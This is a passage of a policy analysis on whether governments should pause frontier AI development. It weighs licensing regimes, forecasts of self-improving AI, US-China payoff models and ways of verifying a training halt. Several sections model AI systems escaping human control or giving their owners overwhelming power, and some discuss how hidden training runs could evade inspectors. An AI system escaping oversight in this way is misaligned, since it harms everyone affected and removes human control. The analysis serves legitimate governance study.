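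The regulator can approve a model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. The law must also specify what happens if the regulator is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposal for mandatory federal evaluation before release, because the evaluators could not block a model and the developer could release it anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline. A legislature that disliked the policy could then defeat it by keeping the evaluators short of staff. Under a licensing system, the developer has to wait for a late decision, so it has a reason to want a well-funded regulator.

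The regulator can suspend or withdraw the licence if the developer breaks a condition or new evidence appears, and the developer can appeal. Withdrawing the licence is useless once anyone can download the model, which is why the Commons committee lists safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap. A regulator would need much stronger evidence before licensing an open release.

Other measures leave the developer free to go ahead:

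| Measure | What the developer must do | Can it proceed without permission? | Example in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Make its case before training or release | No | None known for training a frontier model |
| Transparency duty | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Yes | California |
| Audit | Let outsiders check whether it follows the rules | Yes, unless the law makes passing a condition | Illinois, from 2028 |
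| Voluntary review | Nothing, though it may submit a model | Yes | US order of June 2026 |
| Power to halt | Stop when ordered | Yes, until the order comes | European Commission, within the EU market |

A government power to halt models is the nearest substitute for licensing. The main difference is who has the burden of proof. A developer seeking a licence has to show that its model doesn't have a problem, whereas a government that wants to halt a model has to find the problem and defend its order. If nobody understands a new model well, the developer has to wait under licensing but can continue if the government only has a power to halt.

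The main drawback of licensing is that regulators can be slow, favour large companies with many lawyers, and punish a company that the government dislikes. *Check Before Launch*, by the US think tank Third Way, warns that decisions based on relationships make a government look politicized even when it isn't, and proposes mandatory vetting as the remedy. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot. Many campaigners ask for less than a licence, at least as a first step. ARI and its allies wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for binding safety standards set by government, and called their requests a minimum.

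### Does anyone require a licence today?

No jurisdiction appears to require a licence to develop a frontier model. China comes closest. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. In practice, this works much like a licence to release a model. It does not cover models used only internally, so it would not stop a Chinese developer from automating its research.

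The European Union's AI Act contains the strongest powers over general-purpose models in force in a democracy. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations, and must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate the model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But the developer does not have to wait for the Commission's approval, and a company that loses access to European customers can continue training in California.

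Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes American state laws. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar requirements, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. All three laws will produce useful information, but none requires developers to wait for permission.

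The federal government considered something closer to a licence and then ruled it out. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that officials had publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, instead lets developers volunteer their models for up to 30 days of government review before giving other trusted partners access. Earlier drafts reportedly had 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* notes that companies with government contracts may have little choice about volunteering.

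The order states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing of AI development or distribution. This restrains officials who rely on the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* slightly overstates the clause by calling it an explicit prohibition. Ten days after the signing, the government used export controls to cut off everyone's access to two Anthropic models, so the absence of a licensing requirement did not give developers much certainty.

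The White House Accord that technology companies signed in September is voluntary, and Congress hasn't yet passed any of the bills that would go further. The main ones would create powers to halt a model rather than licences:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to third parties.
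- The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.
- Anthropic's own draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a model that posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. No other agency could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports.

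Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what AI legislation will look like.

Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Commons committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that nothing guarantees action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. That would be a large new power, but companies would still not need permission to start training.

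### How long does oversight take?

The second step of the argument assumes that oversight takes a known minimum time to set up. Past cases took a range of times, but they don't establish a minimum. Official records show when governments signed a text and when it took effect. The table counts from the first formal proposal or negotiation, though the starting dates are more debatable.

| Law or treaty | Start | Agreed | In force | Start to force |
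|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | 3.3 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | First US draft, August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4.5 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | First negotiating session, December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group in Geneva, March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |

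Most of these figures understate how long governments took to act. The UN General Assembly had already called for a non-proliferation treaty in 1961, and chemists had already warned about the ozone layer in 1974. A law or treaty can also be in force before oversight works. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after proposing the Act. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still hadn't decided which incidents companies must report.

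The table also includes only successes, so it leaves out failures such as Canada's AI and Data Act (AIDA). According to AI Safety Gov Tracker, AIGS warned in 2024, two years after the government introduced the act, that there was "no time to drop the AIDA and reintroduce it later".

However, governments can act very fast in an emergency. Britain's Coronavirus Act went from introduction to law in six days in March 2020. Someone who objects to the second step could argue that if AI became dangerous enough, parliaments would act within a week, leaving no gap for a pause to fill.

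This objection is right that there is no fixed minimum, but passing a law doesn't mean a government can use it. The Coronavirus Act mostly gave powers to ministers, police and health officials who already had staff and knew how to do their jobs. An AI licensing authority would have to hire people who understand frontier models, get access to developers' records and decide what counts as adequate evidence, which specialists still dispute. Emergency legislation can't shorten that work to a week. Governments could do much of it in advance, and those that do will have less need for a pause.

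A national licensing system would probably take more than a year to set up, and three years would not be unusual. California's transparency law, which is much simpler than a licensing system, took just under a year to go from introduction to taking effect, or nearly two years counting an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

International governance will usually take longer to establish than licensing. The Montreal Protocol was quick partly because governments had already agreed on a framework convention in 1985, a few companies made most of the chemicals, and those companies could develop substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no substitute to sell. If a government paused development until a treaty as demanding as the Chemical Weapons Convention was in force, the pause could last 17 years. In practice that would be a prohibition, so a government that wants only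 a pause should tie it to a condition that can be met sooner.

### Could the systems arrive first?

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there is at least a 60% chance that an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" will exist by the end of 2028. He put the chance at about 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He based these figures mainly on trends in benchmark scores, which often rise faster than AI's usefulness in real work. His company also benefits when people believe that AI will soon be powerful, though he says he reached this view reluctantly.

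If a government starts work on licensing in January 2027 and takes one year, the system will be ready in January 2028. Clark's forecast gives a 30% chance that the AI arrives before then, if "by 2027" means by the end of that year.

If licensing takes three years, the system will be ready in January 2030, a year after Clark's forecast ends. That forecast gives the AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028, so the chance that it arrives before licensing is at least 60%. If the AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the forecast implies about a 43% chance (30/70) that it arrives during 2028. If the same rate holds in 2029, the chance of arrival before licensing rises to about 77%.

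The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, published very different estimates in June 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival date of 2050. These estimates imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2050. A constant chance of 2.1% a year from 2027 closely matches both figures, giving 40% by 2050 and 79% by 2100.

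| Forecast | Event | Arrives before licensing if that takes one year | Arrives first if it takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI that could build its successor without people | 30% | About 77% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | AGI | About 2% | About 6% |

These forecasts are about different events, so the second row does not refute the first. The institute's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that met this definition would be an excellent AI researcher, since that is one of the occupations, but an AI could build its successor while still being a mediocre lawyer or therapist. So 2% and 6% are better read as rough lower bounds on the probability these experts should give Clark's event. Their estimate for that event could be several times higher.

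The third step requires only that such systems *may* arrive first. The strongest objection to it is that nobody can forecast this well, and a government shouldn't stop a major industry because of one executive's guess. But even if a government gave Clark a one in four chance of being right, and assumed the AI would otherwise certainly not arrive in 2027, it would still face a 7.5% chance of the AI arriving before a one-year licensing process finished. Whether that is enough to justify a pause depends on what happens if the AI does arrive first.

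### How much risk is too much?

To decide whether the lack of licensing justifies a pause, a government needs two more numbers. The first is the chance that an AI built without oversight causes a catastrophe that licensing would have prevented. Multiplying this by the chance that the AI is built before licensing is in place gives the risk of waiting for licensing without a pause. The second is how much of that risk the government will accept.

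The table shows how high the first number has to be before a one-year wait becomes too risky. The reactor standard comes from the essay by Otto Barten's organization, and the loosest ceiling comes from the AI Futures Project. The 1% ceiling is illustrative.

| Risk the government accepts over the year | With Clark's 30%, pause if the chance of catastrophe exceeds | With the experts' 2.1%, pause if it exceeds |
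|---|---|---|
| 0.002% (reactor standard) | 0.007% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 47% |
| 11% (1% a month) | 38% | No value is high enough |

Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% would pause under the reactor standard whichever forecast they believed. Under the 1% ceiling, they would pause if they believed Clark's forecast but not if they believed the experts'. Under the loosest ceiling, they would not pause under either forecast. If licensing took three years and the government accepted a total risk of 1% over that period, the thresholds in the middle row would fall to 1.3% and 16%.

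Two governments that agree about when AGI will arrive can still disagree about a pause, because one accepts more risk or expects less harm. Most public debate about a pause concerns timelines, which are only part of the disagreement.

The calculation leaves out the downsides of a pause. Patients may wait longer for treatments, and a country that pauses alone may lose its lead. The calculation also assumes that a pause removes the whole risk, but a pause in one country leaves foreign developers free to continue. A government can allow for both problems by setting its ceiling higher, but it should do so openly rather than quietly choose a later forecast.

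### Does a pause follow?

The most serious objection to the last step is that a pause needs the governance that is missing. A government without a regulator, a definition of a frontier model or access to data centres can't check whether anyone has stopped. Tessari L'Allié makes a similar point about a worldwide pause, which he thinks would need more cooperation, checking and enforcement than countries have ever managed.

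Within one country, a government that is not ready to license frontier models may still be able to enforce a pause, because a pause takes less expertise. Officials would not have to judge whether a model is safe, only know who is training one above the threshold, and few companies can afford to. A parliament could pass a short law that requires a licence for frontier training and bars the regulator from issuing any until it is ready to assess them.

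The US president might manage a partial version without Congress, though on doubtful legal ground. A memo by the Institute for Law & AI, written while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force, examines whether existing laws could support full licensing and concludes that the short answer is "no". But it describes some pieces that could help:

- Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry, the government could in theory allocate chips only to companies that meet licensing conditions. The memo calls this unprecedentedly aggressive, and no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.
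- The same act protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president approves. The memo suggests that these could include an agreement to pause or to limit the growth of training runs.
- Export controls already restrict who may buy advanced chips, and the government can extend them to some software, as it did with Anthropic's models. They generally can't restrict a model that its developer has published for everyone.

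The act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it, so a president would first need to check which powers remain.

The objection is much stronger between countries. Each state would have to verify that the others had stopped, which could take nearly as much international machinery as a shared licensing system. A lack of national licensing can therefore justify a national pause fairly directly, if the forecast and the accepted risk support one. A lack of international governance justifies asking other states for a joint pause, but they would still need the means to carry it out.

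Opponents also reasonably worry that the pause would never end, because people who dislike AI would have a strong reason to delay the licensing system. At present, developers benefit from delay because they can train freely as long as Congress passes nothing. A pause would give the companies with the most lobbyists a reason to want a regulator quickly, but they would also want a weak one.

### How to set a deadline that works

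A government that doesn't want to pause immediately can set a date by which oversight must exist. Legislators could ignore the date or meet it with a law that changes very little.

Governments often miss deadlines that have no automatic consequence. The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy their stockpiles by 2007 and allowed extensions to 2012, but the United States did not finish until July 2023. The convention survived because inspectors could keep monitoring the remaining weapons. If an AI developer trained a dangerous model during an 11-year delay, that would be much harder to put right.

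The remedy is to make the stop happen unless someone acts, and a law could say:

> From 1 July 2028, nobody may train a frontier model in this country without a licence. If the national audit office has not certified the licensing authority by then, no licences will be available. Parliament may postpone this date once, by up to 90 days, and only by a recorded vote.

A minister who wanted to avoid the stop would then have to get the authority running or persuade parliament to vote publicly for a delay. Parliament could still repeal the whole law, since no legislature can fully bind itself, but repealing it would be more visible than doing nothing.

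To prevent a token law, the audit office should certify what the authority can do, whatever the law is called. It could check whether the authority:

1. can refuse permission before training and before internal use;
2. can see a developer's records and test its models without the developer's consent;
3. can revoke a licence and enforce the stop;
4. has completed a trial assessment of at least one existing frontier model, and published what it learned.

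The state laws, the June order and the federal bills described above would all fail the first test. The fourth test is the hardest to fake, because an authority with six staff and a $2 million budget could not pass it. The auditors should judge only whether the authority is able to make decisions, not whether those decisions are right. They also need to be independent of the technology ministry, which may want a certificate issued early, and of campaigners who may not want one issued at all.

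The choice of deadline depends on which forecast a government believes. On Clark's figures, each month of 2027 adds about 2.5 percentage points to the chance that the AI arrives first, so a July 2028 deadline carries a risk of roughly 45%. A government that believed him would have to stop the most dangerous work now and apply the deadline only to the rest. On the experts' figures, each month adds less than 0.2 points, and a deadline in 2028 or 2029 looks reasonable.

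An international deadline can't work automatically in the same way, because no government can stop training in another country. A state can only promise what it will do itself if governments miss the date, such as voting for a joint pause or closing its market to models trained afterwards. It should also say in advance what kind of agreement would count. The institution that the September Call asked leaders to explore would be only a token measure unless it could do more than hold meetings, such as send inspectors into data centres.

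## Would the United States and China agree to a pause?

Given the views their governments held in December 2026, the United States and China would probably not agree to a pause, since Washington had rejected slowing down and Beijing had avoided the question. Either government could change its mind. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show which beliefs would have to change before they would agree.

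*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The payoffs below come from putting numbers into the paper's formula.

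### Two payoff tables

A state that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 0. If the winner raced, its system has a 15% chance of escaping human control, which harms both states. The two states are equally capable, so each has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state that races while the other stops wins 82% of the time.

Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing control is worth −1. If the United States continues alone, its expected payoff is 82% × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1), or 0.57. The other payoffs are calculated the same way, and each cell lists the American payoff first.

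| Cost of 1 | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **US continues** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

The United States does better by continuing development whether or not China stops, and the same is true for China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries continue and each gets a payoff of 0.28, although each would have got 0.50 if both had stopped.

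Now suppose that losing control would be three times as bad as winning is good.

| Cost of 3 | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| **US continues** | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

The United States now prefers to stop if China stops, but still prefers to continue if China continues, because stopping alone leaves it with most of the danger and little chance of winning. Once both countries have made the same choice, neither gains by changing it alone, so a pause depends on whether each government trusts the other to stop.

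The model assumes the best case for a pause, in which pausing makes superintelligence completely safe and one of the two states still wins afterward. If researchers learned nothing during the pause, it would only postpone the danger.

### Which beliefs turn one table into the other?

For equally capable states, the formula simplifies to a short condition. Each prefers to stop alongside the other when

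C > 2.59W − 1

C is the cost of losing control. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 if the loser benefits just as much to 1 if the loser gets nothing. For a government to favor a joint pause, C must exceed 1.59 when W is 1, as in both tables, or W must be below 0.77 when C is 1. A government can therefore come to favor a pause by fearing the technology more or by caring less about coming second.

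There is a serious argument that countries should worry less about coming second in a race to AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In one of them, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or block a nuclear attack. If he is right, the country that comes second can still deter an invasion. In another, Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a president who expects AGI to bring total victory will act on that expectation even if Fearon is right.

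How likely people are to lose control of AI matters at least as much as how bad it would be. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers. If racing gave the same speed advantage but carried only a 5% risk, the harm from losing control would have to exceed about 6.8 before either state preferred a joint pause, and at 1% it would have to exceed about 38. Someone who agrees that human extinction would be terrible can still want to race if they think it is very unlikely. Trump, who called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, seems to hold roughly this view.

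A large lead can make the leading country willing to pause and the trailing country unwilling. Suppose the cost is 3 and the United States would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The United States would then pause regardless of what China did, because it would probably win anyway and would rather do so safely. But China would continue, since racing alone is worth 0.15 to it and a joint pause only 0.12. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is consistent with this. This is a problem for anyone who, like Amodei, wants both strict chip controls on China and Chinese cooperation on pacing, because the controls widen the US lead.

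*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds a similar switch in a model where countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, so neither ever stops. A country has reason to accelerate only if its expected gain exceeds the shared harm from a riskier AGI. If coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and keeping the baseline pace against an accelerating rival cuts a country's chance of winning from 50% to 20%, the expected gain from accelerating is 30% of 8, or 2.4. Both countries can settle on the baseline pace if the shared harm is greater than that.

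In a version of the model with many rounds, countries earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. Relative to those returns, the net temptation to accelerate counts for one-ninth as much when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round as when it has a 50% chance. Agreement is therefore easier while AGI still seems distant, but that is also when governments are least worried about it.

Some supporters of racing would reject all these tables because they think both countries are better off if both continue. The race experiment starts from that assumption. In each round, players earn 2 each if both play unsafe and 1 each if both play safe. Over the whole game, the pair does better by playing safe only if the risk of disaster from unsafe play can build up to more than about 13%. A government that puts the risk lower would see no benefit in a joint pause.

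### "We will stop if you verifiably stop"

A government that believes the figures in the cost-of-3 table can offer to stop if the other side also stops. Anthropic has made a similar offer to other developers. If the other side accepts and keeps its word, both get 0.50. If it refuses, the first government loses nothing because it hasn't stopped yet.

A government that believes the cost-of-1 table would also accept the offer, but it would continue in secret and get 0.57 instead of 0.28. Since neither government can know what the other believes, each has to estimate how likely the other is to cheat. The next table uses the same model to show how high that estimate can be before a government would reject the offer.

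| How bad losing control would be | Stopping makes sense if the chance that the other side cheats is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | No value is low enough |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 80% |

A moderately frightened government would therefore withdraw its offer to pause over a fairly small doubt about the other's compliance. If neither government can detect cheating, one that really has stopped can do little to remove the other's doubt, because it can't show that it has stopped.

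Inspections make cheating less attractive. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat early enough that both countries go back to racing on equal terms. Even a government that believes the cost-of-1 table would do better to comply if it thought its chance of being caught was above about 24%. If it could keep half its gains from cheating after being caught, that threshold would rise to about 49%. These percentages come from a very simple model, but they suggest that imperfect verification can work if it is quick.

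### What would inspectors have to check?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check that neither was breaking a limit on large training runs, when each has the resources of a state to hide what it is doing. They wrote it at MIRI, which favours an international halt. The process would go roughly as follows:

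1. Each country declares its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors count them and compare the total with manufacturers' records.
2. The countries set aside sites that could not contribute to a large run.
3. At the remaining sites, inspectors check what the chips are doing.
4. Inspectors add up the computing time that nobody has accounted for, and ask whether it would be enough for a prohibited run.
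5. Throughout, both countries look for chips and data centres that the other did not declare.

Accounting for chip use is difficult because a small unexplained share can hide a large training run. If inspectors could account for 95% of a month's work at a data centre with 100,000 chips, 3.6 million hours of chip time would remain unexplained. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, those hours would amount to about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold at which the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission. Two months of such gaps could therefore hide a training run that reaches the threshold.

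Most of the ratings in the last column below follow Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and security cameras | Whether declared chips have moved | Chips that nobody declared | Usable now, with physical access |
| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where a chip is, without a visit | A chip whose secret key someone has extracted | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
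| Power and heat measurements | Whether a large site is busy | Whether it is training a model or serving customers | Usable now, but weak evidence |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily train one model together | Training methods that need less communication | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | Whether a company's records are true | Work outside the sample | Needs a data centre that both countries trust |
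| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether a chip is doing its declared work | Successful tampering | One design could take under two years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false records | Projects whose staff stay silent | Usable now |
| Satellites and other intelligence | New buildings and power lines | Small sites | Usable now |

The slow-connection method would let a company keep serving customers while making it hard to combine its chips for a large training run. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow links to everything outside it. Slow links are enough for running a finished model, because only text needs to enter and leave each group, but training one model across many groups requires them to constantly exchange large amounts of data.

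Measuring electricity use is much less intrusive but also less informative. A meter can show that a site's chips are in heavy use, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what the chips are working on, especially if the operator is trying to mislead the inspectors. Temporary access to the company's code would help, because inspectors could learn what each kind of work looks like on the meter.

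To find hidden sites, governments would have to combine clues. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply cooling and other data-centre equipment, and comparing buildings with their plans to look for secret rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. An implausible explanation would also justify an inspection, such as a leading AI company's claim that it was spending $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

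Secret training is harder to detect when it is spread over many small sites. A site with five thousand chips might draw seven or eight megawatts including cooling, which makes it easy to mistake for an ordinary industrial site, and several such sites could work on one model. Whistleblowers and records of who bought each chip would still work, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres.

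They conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, but that most of the methods they describe need years of research first. Both can be true because physical access can often replace missing technology. A government that admits inspectors to every large data centre doesn't have to wait for a better chip. Where inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, MIRI's draft agreement would require the owner to switch them off, which is easy to check.

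### Are training runs harder to monitor than missile silos?

Anthropic thinks a pause would be harder to verify than nuclear arms control. It cites the strong incentive to cheat, and says training runs are far easier to conceal and use general-purpose inputs. The United States and the Soviet Union also took decades to build the infrastructure and trust for their nuclear inspections, and Anthropic doesn't expect to have that long. It thinks even detecting a violation is much harder with AI than with other technologies, and verification is a higher standard than detection because each side must be confident that the other has complied.

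The United States and China could not verify a pause with the methods used for early nuclear arms control. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spies instead. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, which has only one purpose, but the important evidence about a data centre is inside the building, which looks the same from above whether its chips are answering customers or training a new model.

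Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI often use identical technology, so inspectors who saw enough to verify an agreement would also see military and commercial secrets. China would worry that American inspectors were choosing targets, and the United States would worry that Chinese inspectors were stealing designs.

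Anthropic's comparison is still a little too pessimistic about the largest training runs. They need enormous amounts of power and chips from a handful of manufacturers, and in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) think China would probably notice if the United States were getting close to superintelligence. Anthropic's argument is stronger for small, scattered projects, which a pause would give a cheating government a reason to build.

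### Who would gain from a pause?

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, responded to the Statement on Superintelligence by pointing to the Alibaba head's plan to build superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion. It argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel et al.). Anthropic makes a similar argument about companies. When it dropped its promise to pause in February, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026).

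This argument is convincing about one country stopping alone, and both payoff tables support it. It doesn't apply to a joint pause unless one side cheats or gains more from the delay. Gordon Goldstein, in the Council on Foreign Relations essay on Anthropic's warning, suspects that China would gain more. He thinks the American lead depends mainly on access to computing power, which China is determined to match, and that Beijing has shown interest in safeguards largely to blunt that lead. Chinese officials could just as easily suspect that a pause would keep China in second place. Which suspicion is more plausible depends on the length of the pause. Six months would leave the American lead almost intact, while ten years could give China time to build its own advanced chips.

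Other critics think companies would be the winners, whichever country came out ahead. A company that already has one of the best models would certainly benefit if nobody could build a better one. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development while both were competing to dominate the market before selling shares to the public. In September, Chinese state media made a similar charge about countries.

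Whether a pause protects the leading companies depends on what it forbids. If nobody may train a new frontier model, the leading companies keep the best products. If developers may train anything up to the level of today's best model, competitors can catch up. A useful test of the leading companies' sincerity is therefore whether they would accept the second kind of pause. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply lets "the least cautious actors" catch up. That is a reasonable worry about safety, and it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. But a company can profit from a policy that is good for everyone else too, so governments should judge a pause by its terms.

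As a remedy for the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would join partly because governments would pay more for their products and shut non-members out of lucrative markets. The cartel might well work, but safety rules like these can come close to protecting the leaders, and smaller developers would have good reason to complain.

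### Does any state gain from a system it cannot control?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. States would race to superintelligence only if they expected it to give the winner a decisive military advantage. But a system that could overwhelm any army would also be extremely dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. It would probably also have improved very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.

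Katzke and Futerman also describe a trap for the leading country. If rivals can steal its research, its lead disappears. If they can't, a nuclear-armed rival might attack its data centres before the system is ready. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own government. They conclude that states face a situation more like the cost-of-3 table than the cost-of-1 table, so cooperation makes sense for each state if they can trust each other.

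The argument works well against someone who wants AI to bring permanent military dominance. It has less force against someone who expects AGI to bring faster growth, better weapons and a lead of a few years. Such a person might see a smaller gain but also much less danger, and could still want to build AGI first. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and the payoff tables showed that a lot depends on that likelihood.

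### Could faster development be safer?

In her contribution to the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. When governments can't tell what a rival has or intends, they assume the worst. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. A faster and fairly open path to AGI, she argues, would shorten that period. AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade, for example, and so avoid wars that begin with a misunderstanding.

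Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. This fits the Forecasting Research Institute's expert median of 2050, but not Clark's forecast of AI that could build its own successor by 2028. If Clark is right, the murky period may be nearly over, and there is less to gain from shortening it.

She also assumes that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got from published test results and records of computing power and energy use. Inspectors would need much of this information to verify a pause. So her argument is strong against a secret race and against an unverifiable pause. But a verified pause would reduce the uncertainty that worries her, because each side would know where the other had stopped.

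In the next paper, Miles Brundage argues the opposite, that speed is itself the danger because competitors cut corners. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if others did. Companies that once held models back for many months were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. The break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during the companies' own tests, fit Brundage's account better than Kreps's. But they don't refute hers, because she asked for both speed and transparency, and development in 2026 was fast but not very transparent.

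A government that can't decide between these views has another option. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to focus on becoming resilient enough to avoid disaster however AGI arrives, rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

### What would show that either government had changed its mind?

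Another speech by a Chinese official expressing concern about AI would be weak evidence of a change in China's position, because officials have made such statements for years while China kept developing frontier AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of them. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and in 2025 a vice premier warned in Davos against reckless competition between countries. MIRI reads these statements as signs of a willingness to coordinate, which seems fair.

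American concern is similarly hard to judge. Roussel and colleagues infer that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the polls measure voters' concern, which can rise even as the government's falls.

Actions that a government would find expensive or uncomfortable are better evidence that its beliefs have changed, because it would be unlikely to take them otherwise.

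| Government | Little evidence of a change | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Trump says again that he doesn't mind guardrails | He asks Congress for the power to inspect data centres and stop training, or says what China would have to do for the United States to stop |
| China | An official warns again about losing control | The foreign ministry says China would stop if the United States did, or regulators start to limit models that companies use only internally |
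| Either | The two sides agree to keep talking | It pays for verification research, declares its AI chips or lets the other's inspectors into a data centre |

Each of these signs could still mislead. A government might fund verification research mainly to learn about its rival's data centres, or hide a real change of mind to get better terms. American officials might ask for inspection powers because of cyberattacks, without having changed their view of China.

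The most informative event would be a month-long trial in which each country let the other's inspectors check one large data centre. Neither side would have to stop any work, but both would risk exposing secrets, and they would be unlikely to take that risk unless they thought they might one day want a pause. The trial would also show whether inspectors can tell training from ordinary use when the operator cooperates. If they can't, both governments would know that a conditional offer was still too risky to accept.

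## What would a pause consist of, and what would end it?

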